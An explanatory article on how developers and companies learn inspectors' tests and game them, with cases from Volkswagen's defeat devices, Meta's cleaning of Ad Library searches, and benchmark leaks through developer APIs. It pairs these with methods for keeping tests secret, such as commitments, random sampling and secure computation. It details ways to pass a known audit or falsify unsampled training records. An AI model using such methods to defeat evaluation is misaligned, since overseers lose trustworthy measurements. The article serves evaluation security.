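# How AI developers learn inspectors' tests, and how verification can keep those tests secret

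## What an inspector of AI systems needs to keep secret

In an external inspection of AI, somebody outside a company checks its AI system or the records of how the company built it. The inspector may be a regulator, a government safety institute, a hired auditor or, in proposals for international agreements, a treaty body. The company under inspection, called the developer, owns the training data and the model, which is the trained program and the learned numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour. Developers have obvious reasons to keep both secret. Inspectors also need secrecy, because a developer that learns exactly what an inspector will look at can sometimes pass the inspection while breaking the rule it is meant to check.

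Suppose a law forbids training on a certain collection of stolen medical records, and an inspector wants to know whether a developer used it. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs of training runs, uses the term "exclusion query" for a check of whether a given sample stayed out of training. To run this check, the inspector has to supply search terms, such as the collection's name or a few hundred of its records. If the search runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can read those terms. It can then make the search come back clean by deleting the matching records from the copy it shows, or by rewording them so that an exact search misses them. For its next model, it can pass the same search by training on a different stolen collection.

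### What each secret is worth to a developer

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say that an inspector may need to hide the datasets in a test and the methods and metrics behind it. An inspector may also need to hide search lists, sampling choices and thresholds for much the same reason, though what a developer gains from learning each one varies a good deal.

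The test items themselves are the most directly useful thing for a developer to learn. A test of a language model is often a file of questions with known answers. If those questions, or close copies, get into the training data (researchers call this contamination), the model can answer from memory, and its score stops measuring how well it handles new questions. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train on large parts of the internet, and a question that passes through a developer's servers may be logged and later used for training.

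A search list contains no answers. It tells the developer what to remove and, by omission, what it can safely keep.

Knowledge of a method or metric lets the developer aim at the measurement. Suppose an inspector scores a filter for dangerous requests by its true positive rate, the share of dangerous requests that it catches. A developer that knows this can make the filter block nearly everything. The rate goes to almost 100% and the filter is useless. Bucknall and colleagues use the same metric to make the point, and at least one government inspector acts on the worry: in the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the institute explains that it keeps details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". (Supervisors in other fields, banking among them, have had reasons to publish theirs.)

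An inspector needs to keep its sampling choices secret wherever a full check is impractical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an inspector who repeats randomly chosen short segments of a training run, each between two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). A developer that has falsified a tenth of its records will escape detection about one time in 25 if the inspector samples 30 segments. If the developer knows in advance which 30 will be checked, it needs honest records only for those segments to escape detection every time.

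It is less clear whether an inspector needs to keep thresholds secret. If the inspector raises an alarm only when more than a certain share of a banned collection turns up, a developer that knows the share can stay just under it. But a threshold is often the rule itself, and people subject to a rule can reasonably expect to know it. How much a leaked threshold helps a developer depends on how closely the measured quantity tracks what the rule is meant to control.

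Some tests also contain classified or hazardous material, such as questions about cyberattacks that only a government expert could have written. If these tests leak, the questions themselves may help an attacker, even if the developer never tries to cheat.

### The mutual privacy problem

The developer has its own secrets, and the inspector needs some of them. Bucknall and colleagues define the resulting conflict with sets. Write I_M for everything the model's owner knows and I_E for everything the evaluator (the inspector) knows. Each side has a private set, P_M inside I_M and P_E inside I_E, which it wants to keep from the other. Each side also has a set of things it requires from the other, so R_E, the inspector's requirements, lies inside I_M, and R_M lies inside I_E. There is a privacy problem if

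P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅,

that is, if the inspector requires something that the developer wants to keep private, or if the same holds with the parties exchanged. (The paper's verbal gloss on this formula has the two parties the wrong way round; the caption to its diagram has them right.) A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps are nonempty:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

In the medical records case, the overlap P_M ∩ R_E plainly contains the training data. It is less obvious what belongs in P_E ∩ R_M. Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer may have no explicit need to see an inspector's test, which here is the search list. But the developer does need assurance that the inspector stays within agreed limits and handles the developer's secrets carefully, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the inspection. The second overlap therefore depends partly on technology, and much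 of the conflict would go away if the developer could get the same assurance without watching.

A survey of the existing proposals in early 2025 found that nearly all of them protected only the developer. One let auditors send programs to a private model, but only after its owner had read and approved the code. Two proposals based on zero-knowledge proofs assumed that the owner could see the whole audit, and a set of technical and legal safeguards for deeper access kept the model on the developer's own servers. The closest to an exception used protected hardware to shield both sides, but it still exposed the model's architecture to the inspector. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a basic workflow that also favours the developer, used by OpenMined, an organisation that builds open-source privacy software. A researcher proposes questions, the model's owner approves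 them, and the researcher receives answers and learns nothing else about the model.

Part of the explanation is bargaining power, since inspections were mostly voluntary and a developer that disliked an inspector's terms could refuse to be inspected. The gap has narrowed a little since then. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) reports a test designed to protect both the developer and the inspector.

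### Why passing a known test proves so little

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) gives a short mathematical argument for hiding the test (Lemma 1).

Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible answers, of which there are at least two. The task is a function T that assigns the right answer T(x) to every input x. The test is a finite set S of inputs. Let μ be the probability distribution of inputs in real use, so that μ(S) is the chance that a real input is one of the test items. The lemma is that some model M answers every item in S correctly but errs in real use with probability 1 − μ(S).

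The proof constructs M directly. For x in S, set M(x) = T(x). For any x outside S, pick some answer y′ different from T(x), which is possible because Y has at least two members, and set M(x) = y′. Then M agrees with T on the whole test and disagrees with T everywhere else. The inputs on which it errs are exactly those outside S, and their probability is 1 − μ(S). ∎

If the test items make up one millionth of real use, a model with a perfect score can be wrong on all the rest. The lemma assumes that X is infinite, but the construction also works for a finite X if the test leaves out most of the inputs the model will receive.

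The lemma does not show that anyone could easily build such a model. To build M, a developer would have to know the right answer to every input so that M could avoid giving it outside the test. If there were only two possible answers, the developer could flip M's answers outside the test and have a perfect model. A real cheat would take less work. The developer would train the model on the test items and have it do whatever is cheap or profitable elsewhere. This seems feasible, at least on a small scale. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a known audit set with over 99% accuracy and score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

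Volkswagen used published details of American emissions tests to cheat on them. According to the US Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), the company's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and would also sell. So they wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles, the fixed patterns of driving that regulators run in the laboratory. When the software detected a test, it switched the car to a clean mode. On the road, the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. The discrepancy came to light after West Virginia University published measurements taken on the road, outside the official cycles.

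The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by making part of its test secret. On 25 September 2015, it announced that it would begin screening for such software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In a letter to manufacturers that day, Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned of extra tests under any conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use, without specifying them. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," the agency's Christopher Grundler said, as Good Morning America reported.

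An AI developer would find it easier to cheat on tests than Volkswagen did. A car in an inspector's garage needs software to detect that it is being tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that AI developers usually know about every test and keep control of the system throughout, so they may not need detection software.

### Fixing the model before the test

In ordinary statistics, a few thousand random test items give a good estimate of a model's error rate, provided the model is independent of the test set. Buchsbaum and colleagues point to this condition to explain why Lemma 1 only seems to contradict the usual results.

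To see where the assumption enters, hold one model fixed and let its true error rate be ℓ. Now draw n test items at random from the inputs of real use. The model gets each item wrong with probability ℓ, independently of the others, so the observed error rate settles near ℓ as n grows. A standard bound makes this precise:

Pr(|observed error − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

The bound holds for any model, however badly or dishonestly made, if the developer fixes the model independently of the test items. Independence is the exact requirement, and drawing the items after the model is chosen is one way to meet it. If the developer sees the items and then chooses the model, the items no longer behave like random draws for that model, and the bound fails. The model M in the lemma is chosen in this way.

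Luck and colleagues turn the requirement into a procedure with three steps: commit, sample, prove. The developer first sends the inspector a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, and the developer cannot feasibly find a different model that matches it. The inspector draws the test items only after receiving the commitment, then shows them to the developer, who proves how the committed model performs on them. With 10,000 items and a margin δ of two percentage points, the bound puts the chance of a misleading result below one in a thousand. Halving the margin to one point takes 40,000 items. If the rule allows 5% errors, an inspector with 10,000 items would pass any model that errs on at most 7% of them, and could be confident that a passing model's true error rate is no higher than 9%.

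The threshold and metric in this procedure are both public. Independence guarantees that the score is an honest measurement of whatever the inspector chose to measure. It doesn't fix a badly chosen metric, so the filter that blocks everything would still get a perfect true positive rate.

In theory, an inspector could do without a secret test if the developer could only have picked its model from a sufficiently simple class. Statistical learning theory then bounds the gap between performance on the test and performance in real use for every model in the class at once. Buchsbaum and colleagues doubt that regulators could use this, because the inspector would have to verify that the developer never tried anything outside the class at any point in development.

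### One-time tests and reusable tests

In the commit-sample-prove procedure, the test has to stay secret only until the developer has committed to a model. After that the test may be known, so it can be used only once. School examinations work the same way. Buchsbaum and colleagues note that the American College Board could test 1.8 million prospective students in 2017 with seven forms of the SAT, because everyone sitting on a given date took the same form at the same time. Each date requires a new test, which for a system that detects pedestrians means creating new scenes and labelling them by hand.

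A reusable test, which the inspector plans to run again on another model or developer, has to stay secret after use. This is harder than keeping a test secret only until it is run, because even the scores reveal a little about the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats repeated use of the same evaluation data as a breach of the independence condition, because developers shape later models in response to earlier results.

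How long an inspector needs to keep something secret depends on what it is. Sampling choices can become public once the developer has committed to its checkpoints. Test items can also become public if the inspector can replace them. A search list usually has to stay secret longer, because the inspector wants to use it on other companies. Classified material may have to stay secret permanently.

In the case of the medical records, the developer could commit to its training data before the inspector names the collection. That stops the developer from deleting records afterwards, but not from leaving the stolen collection out of the data it commits to. *Training Witnesses* therefore aims to show that the declared inputs produced the model, with no undeclared updates.

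### The basic tools

Commitments deal with timing. Other tools let the parties compute something while hiding the inputs, and they differ in whose inputs they hide.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A developer can use one to prove that its committed model answers 95% of certain items correctly without showing the weights. In the version that Luck and colleagues describe, the test items are part of the statement, so the developer sees them. This is acceptable if the inspector uses the test only once, but it makes the test unsuitable for reuse.

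Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their inputs without showing those inputs to each other. The inspector puts in the test, the developer puts in the model, and only the score comes out. The method is slow, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. When Buchsbaum and colleagues ran a model of 32 small decision trees on loan applicants' data, the computation took 15.4 seconds on three servers, and each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others. A modern language model has billions of weights.

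A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read what is inside. Both sides can send their secrets into it and agree on what may leave. Before they send anything, they can check which program the enclave is running through an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software. Enclaves are far faster than multi-party computation, but both sides have to trust the chip and the company that made it.

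## Meta and the search terms of Japanese regulators

Japanese regulators had none of these protections in 2024, when they used a public website to check Facebook and Instagram for scam advertisements. They were inspecting an advertising business, not an AI model, but the check worked much like the search for stolen medical records. In both, the inspector typed terms into a search tool that ran on the inspected company's own computers. On 31 December 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported what happened next, using internal documents from Meta, which owns both platforms. The story was part of the work that won Horwitz and Engen Tham a Pulitzer Prize.

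The ads promoted fake investments or used AI to fake celebrity endorsements. On 21 June 2024, Japan's communications ministry asked the large platforms to act (総務省, 2026). It questioned the companies that October and published its findings in November.

Meta's Ad Library, launched in 2018, is a database of ads that anyone can search by keyword. Meta's staff noticed that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company fought scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched to find fraudulent ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparently fraudulent ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. After a few months, a staff memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in the last four days. Staff said they aimed to make problematic content "not findable"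 for "regulators, investigators and journalists". The memo also mentioned an interview in which Fumiaki Kobayashi, a ruling-party legislator, had said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing.

Meta feared that Japan would make advertiser verification compulsory, which would require it to check every advertiser's identity before running an ad. Staff thought the company could introduce these checks in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that introducing them worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue if Meta blocked unverified advertisers. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8% is about $7.9 billion. Cleaning up a list of searches would presumably have cost far less. Japan did not make verification compulsory, but Reuters does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. The ministry declined to comment.

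According to Reuters, Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" that it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built a "vast keyword list by country" to imitate what regulators might look for. They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so ads that Meta had already blocked dropped out of the search results. Whenever an ad turned up in a new search, Meta's systems ran their enforcement checks on it again. Managers had proposed removing keyword search, but Meta kept it because it was wary of how regulators would react.

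Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that none of this was misleading and called the suggestion "disingenuous". He said that ads Meta removes from the library also disappear from its platforms, and that staff check the library regularly because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platforms. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside more effective tools. He also said that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said it had set aggressive targets for the countries with the most scams. Meta also told TheBlaze that it disputes Reuters' account of the playbook document.

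### How the search terms reached Meta

Suppose an official types a celebrity's name into the Ad Library. The query goes to Meta's servers, which have to read it to find matching ads and can keep a record of it. Records from many users show which terms are popular in Japan. Meta doesn't need to know which users are officials, because the most popular terms will probably include theirs. Its staff can then enter the same terms, see similar results and delete the scams. When the official repeats the search a week later, it shows no scams.

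Reuters does not explain how staff found the popular terms. Stored queries are the most obvious way, but there are other possibilities. Regulators also gave information away. In a 2024 document, policy staff complained that regulators would open the library and show them several similar scam ads. Meta must have learned a good deal from this about what the regulators were searching for. Other terms, such as "free gift" or "guaranteed profit", were easy to guess. Cryptography that hides a query from the company running the search would have stopped Meta from reading the terms off its servers, but not from guessing them or hearing them in meetings.

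The automatic recheck needs no keyword list. Even a term that nobody at Meta had thought of sends the ads it finds back through the fraud filters, so the act of searching changes what the next search will find. If the recheck happens after the results appear, an inspector gets one good look with each new term. If it happens before, the inspector may not get even that. (Reuters does not give the order.)

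### What the deletions did to the measurement

The deleted ads were real scams, as far as anyone has shown, and deleting them stopped people from seeing them. Reuters acknowledges that the tactic removed some of the advertising that regulators wanted gone, so Meta's first point is fair. But scams on the platforms may have fallen much less than scams in the search results.

An invented example shows how far measured prevalence can fall below true prevalence. Suppose there are 5,000 search terms for finding scam ads. Each term returns 100 ads, 10 of them scams, and no ad appears under two terms. The library then holds 500,000 ads, of which 50,000 (10%) are scams. A regulator searches 50 of the terms and sees 5,000 ads, of which 500 (also 10%) are scams. The company learns the 50 terms and deletes those 500 scams. When the regulator searches the same terms again, it measures a prevalence of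 zero, although 49,500 of the remaining 499,500 ads (9.9%) are scams.

More generally, let q be the share of all scam ads that the searched terms find, and let d be the fraction of those ads that the company deletes. The number of scam ads in the search results falls by the fraction d, but the total number falls by only the fraction qd. In the example, q is 1% and d is 100%, so the percentage fall in the search results is 100 times the fall in the total.

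How misleading the Japanese searches became therefore depends largely on q, the share of scam ads that the searched terms covered, which nobody outside Meta knows. It may have been well above 1%, because regulators pick terms that scammers use, and a few famous names might account for a large share of the fraud. If the terms covered half of all scam ads, cleaning them up would have been serious enforcement, and the searches would have overstated the overall reduction only by a factor of two. Meta could have tested this by comparing scam rates under the terms it targeted with rates under terms it left alone. If the clean-up was part of a general improvement, both should have fallen. Reuters describes no such comparison in the documents.

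Stone's inference from the library to the platforms is sound only if Meta chooses what to delete without looking at what outsiders search for. Staff seem to have understood that the library and the platforms could differ, since they wrote of managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Sandeep Abraham, a fraud investigator who left Meta in 2023, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Meta did have a broader internal measure, a late 2024 estimate that scams and other banned ads would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue. Stone called the estimate rough and too inclusive, and said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

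Japan's police publish counts of investment fraud cases conducted through social media, which Meta cannot edit. *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り* (2026), in 日本時事新聞, gives the monthly totals. The police recorded 9,523 cases in 2025, 48.5% more than the year before, which implies an average of about 530 a month in 2024. The count was well below that in January and February 2025, at 352 and 334, and had risen to 1,326 by December. The low start is consistent with a real reduction in scam ads around the end of 2024, but any such reduction didn't last. The figures don't show Meta's share, because they cover every platform and many victims first met the fraudsters through messages or ordinary posts. Among the 3,785 cases that began with an ad in 2025, YouTube was the most common source.

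### What would have helped

The regulators could have changed their search terms every time. In the invented example, if a regulator draws 50 new terms at random after the clean-up, on average only 0.5 of them will have been cleaned, and the regulator will measure a prevalence of about 9.9%. The company can respond by cleaning more terms, as Meta did with its keyword lists, but the longer its list gets, the closer it comes to removing scams everywhere, which is what the regulator wanted. This method is weaker when the terms can't be random words, because the number of useful terms is limited. Japanese investors would trust only a limited number of celebrities with their savings, for example, and Meta can list them too.

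Regulators would have protected their search terms better by copying the data before searching it. A regulator could download the library, or a large random part of it, and search the copy on its own computers. Meta could see that somebody had taken a copy but not what they searched for in it, and it couldn't delete anything from the copy afterwards. The regulator could use the same terms again on the next month's copy. Meta would still control what went into each copy, so the regulator would need to check that it was complete, for example by looking for ads that users had reported seeing. Copying the Ad Library exposes no company secrets because it is public, but an AI developer would object much more strongly to handing over its training data.

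Taiwan has taken some steps in this direction. Its digital ministry told Reuters that it had built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and opened a portal where citizens can report fraudulent ones. Taiwan also requires platforms to verify all advertisers. The ministry said that stricter regulations had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94% in a year. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. These figures are hard to compare because the ministry's cover a longer period and several measures at once. Meta's staff also found that when ads were blocked in Taiwan, its systems showed them more often to users elsewhere, so a national regulator could measure scam ads in its own country accurately and still mistake displacement for a worldwide improvement.

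A third option is to sample the ads people see instead of searching the library. A regulator could recruit a panel of volunteers, without telling Meta who they are, and record the ads on their screens. If 1% of ad views are scams, 10,000 independently sampled views would be enough to estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Real views aren't independent. According to Meta's documents, people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them, so the regulator would need a larger panel and would have to make sure it included the kind of people scammers reach. But Meta could lower the result only by showing fewer scams to people in general, or by finding out who was on the panel.

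In November 2025, Horwitz ran a simpler test by buying ads that promised a return of 10% a week. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta had no list of search terms to prepare for, though Horwitz used his real name and told the agencies placing them that the ads broke Meta's rules. This kind of test measures how easily a scam gets through, but it doesn't show how many scams there are. Horwitz also bought the ads through agency accounts that Meta gives special protection, so an ordinary advertiser might have had less success.

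### Regulators in 2026

Japan has since asked platforms to do much of what Meta was trying to avoid, but has not required it. The Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026) records that on 7 August 2026 the government wrote to large platforms about fraudulent impersonation ads, asking them to verify advertisers reliably, be more open about who is behind an ad and deal promptly with removal requests. Under the cabinet's plan of 21 July, 内閣官房's *デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画* (2026), the government will consider legislation if necessary.

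The communications ministry now checks the platforms mainly through written questions and hearings. In its July assessment, according to 日本時事新聞, all five of the largest companies said they verified advertisers according to risk, but none explained which risks led to which checks. Meta was one of four that disclosed too little about removals. The companies have until 16 March 2027 to report their own figures on matters such as how many ads they rejected over failed identity checks and how long removals took. The ministry is also following the number of fraud cases in police statistics, which fell to 483 in September 2026, and has warned that a fall on one platform may mean the fraud has moved to another.

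On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or take effective measures against it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Its sources included public evidence, complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, and Meta's answers to its questions. The Commission also found that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting scam ads, which makes a fall in user reports weaker evidence that scams have become rarer.

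According to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year, but it did not say how many it had missed.

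## Private test sets run through the developer's own servers

Most outside tests of commercial language models share a weakness with the Japanese regulators' searches, because the inspector's questions go to the inspected company's own computers. The model runs only on the developer's servers, so the inspector sends questions through an API (application programming interface), the channel that customers' software also uses. Encryption hides each question on its way across the internet, but the server has to decrypt it because the model works on plain text. The developer therefore has access to both the question and the model's answer, and may have stored them.

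In a test run through the developer's API, the correct answers stay with the inspector. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an input leak, where only the test questions get into the training data, from an input-output leak, where the answers get in too. An API test directly risks only an input leak, but a developer with the questions can try to work out the answers. The difficulty depends on the test. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, while research mathematics requires expensive specialists. In both cases, the work shrinks as models improve, because a model that gets most of a test right has already produced most of the answers.

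If a developer publishes a model's weights, the inspector can run the model on its own machines without sending the developer its questions. The strongest models' weights are not published. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) said it kept its methods confidential, but a government inspector that does this still gives the developer its questions if the model stays on the developer's servers.

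### Promises in place of secrecy

Inspectors rely on developers' promises to keep test questions secret. A confidentiality contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them. Under a no-logging or zero-data-retention term, the developer agrees not to store prompts and replies after the model has responded. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, requires zero data retention from every company whose models it tests.

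An inspector can check very little of this from outside. It can sue over a breach of contract if it learns of one, but the breach would happen on machines it cannot see. It can confirm that its account has the zero-retention setting on, but not that the servers discard everything, including error logs and backups. Running the test in a secure enclave would let the inspector verify the software that handles its questions, but an ordinary API offers no such check.

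On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models. It keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists two such models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

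By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations, but only through a controlled path, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can get access logs and add their own encryption keys. For an inspector, an access log is arguably better evidence than a settings switch, although it records only access through the controlled path.

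The exceptions matter more for safety tests. When automated systems flag a conversation as potentially harmful, people can review it, and Anthropic may keep it beyond 30 days. A test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon consists of prompts that such systems are built to flag. So the questions that an inspector most wants to keep secret are probably the ones the developer's staff are most likely to see.

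ARC Prize responded by declining to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The refusal protected the test but left the public without a verified score for one of the leading models. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* included scores for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, but it is unclear what retention terms applied to that test.

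### How ARC-AGI divides its tasks

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and produces a new grid that follows it. The ARC Prize foundation sorts the puzzles by who may see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs and a private set to decide its prize competition. In ARC-AGI-2, these two sets have 120 tasks each.

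ARC Prize introduced the semi-private set with a leaderboard open to solutions that call paid APIs (*Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*). Commercial companies don't hand over their models, so the questions have to be sent to the companies, and afterwards nobody can prove that they stayed secret. This is apparently why ARC Prize keeps these models off the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the private set "theoretically free from leakage" and says the semi-private tasks carry some risk of leakage because commercial APIs have received them.

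Entrants in the competition submit programs that run where the test questions are kept, without using outside services, and the winners publish their code. This is much safer for the test, but it means the strongest commercial models never get a score on the private set.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its semi-private tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also keeps web search off during tests, because a model's search queries could expose the tasks online. To look for leaks, it compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can overfit to the public tasks more easily, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

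But the gap in this comparison also narrows when models get better overall. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. A model that gets almost everything right on both sets will have a small gap whether or not anything leaked.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 2026 competition. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The teams' programs can run offline, so an API leak is a poor explanation for their improvement. They are different systems from the commercial models, but their success makes it more plausible that the high semi-private scores reflect real skill at this kind of puzzle.

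GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software features designed by OpenAI, and 70.3% with the standard set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

### FrontierMath and its owner

OpenAI had most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, before anyone ran the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for all but 50, a holdout set for which it receives only the statements. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

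This came out in stages. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because their agreement required OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model that December, with a record FrontierMath score. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until early 2025, after complaints. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch admitted that the agreement had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor.

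Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong that the safeguard against training on the problems was a verbal agreement. An unwritten promise is hard to enforce, and a promise not to train on problems doesn't obviously rule out using them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI said that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o3 at all. Work on the problems had begun only a few months earlier, which left little time for that, but nobody outside the company could check the claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch was still finishing that set when it published its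 clarification.

A holdout of 50 problems can catch only a large effect. Suppose a model can really solve 25% of FrontierMath, and the 50 problems are about as hard as the other 250. Without any leak, the difference between its scores on the two groups has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. A gap has to reach about 13 points before it stands out clearly from chance. If memorisation raised the score on the 250 problems from 25% to 33%, Epoch would probably miss it. The holdout also hides only the solutions. OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, or train on similar ones, without breaking any promise about the solutions.

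Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems from Epoch.

The benchmark is now close to exhausted. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score by September 2026 at 94%. If that figure covers all 300 problems, memorising the 250 disclosed solutions cannot fully explain it. A model that solved only those 250 would score 83.3%. To reach 94%, or 282 problems, it would also have to solve at least 32 of the 50 whose solutions Epoch withheld.

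### What a leak adds to a score

To measure the effect of leaked questions, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small language models from scratch. The training data was ordinary web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million weights, and the researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

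With ten or fewer copies of the test in the training text, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The largest model was trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text.

The models had memorized the solutions without learning any general mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, as low as it was without contamination.

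A single copy still left a trace. The researchers also measured loss, a number that falls as a model assigns higher probability to the reference solutions. They fitted a curve to the loss L for training compute C and R copies of the test:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

The last term shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Without contamination, E was 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. If the curve holds far beyond the models the researchers trained, one copy lowered the loss more than any amount of extra compute would have. But the practical benefit was small, because one copy did not noticeably improve the models' answers.

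This is mildly reassuring about API leaks, because a developer that carelessly trained on its logs after one inspection might add only one copy of the questions, without the reference solutions. But the threshold of 100 copies may not carry over to commercial models, which are much larger. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but also that further training on fresh text diluted the effect. Commercial models train on a great deal of text, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger for them.

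The experiments suggest ways to detect memorisation. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which the user can often adjust. Moving from no randomness to a common setting of 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved those of lightly contaminated ones. A model reciting a long solution has to get every token right, so one random slip can disrupt the recitation. Rewording the questions is a more direct check and needs no access to the developer's settings, though the reworded questions also go to the developer's servers.

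### Accident, intent and practice

Contamination can be accidental, because people post benchmarks, solutions and discussions of both on the web. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used two mathematics benchmarks to look for signs of contamination in 31 open models. They gave each model the start of a problem and checked whether it could predict the next few tokens exactly. They then compared how often it succeeded on the original problems and on paraphrased versions.

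About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the benchmarks' training sections. That is generally legitimate, but it makes comparisons unfair when developers don't disclose it. The possible test leaks were smaller. One model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly predicted every sampled five-token sequence in 25 problems from the MATH test set. Xu and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. Their method could also miss leaks, because a model that had seen both sections of a benchmark could look much like one that had seen neither.

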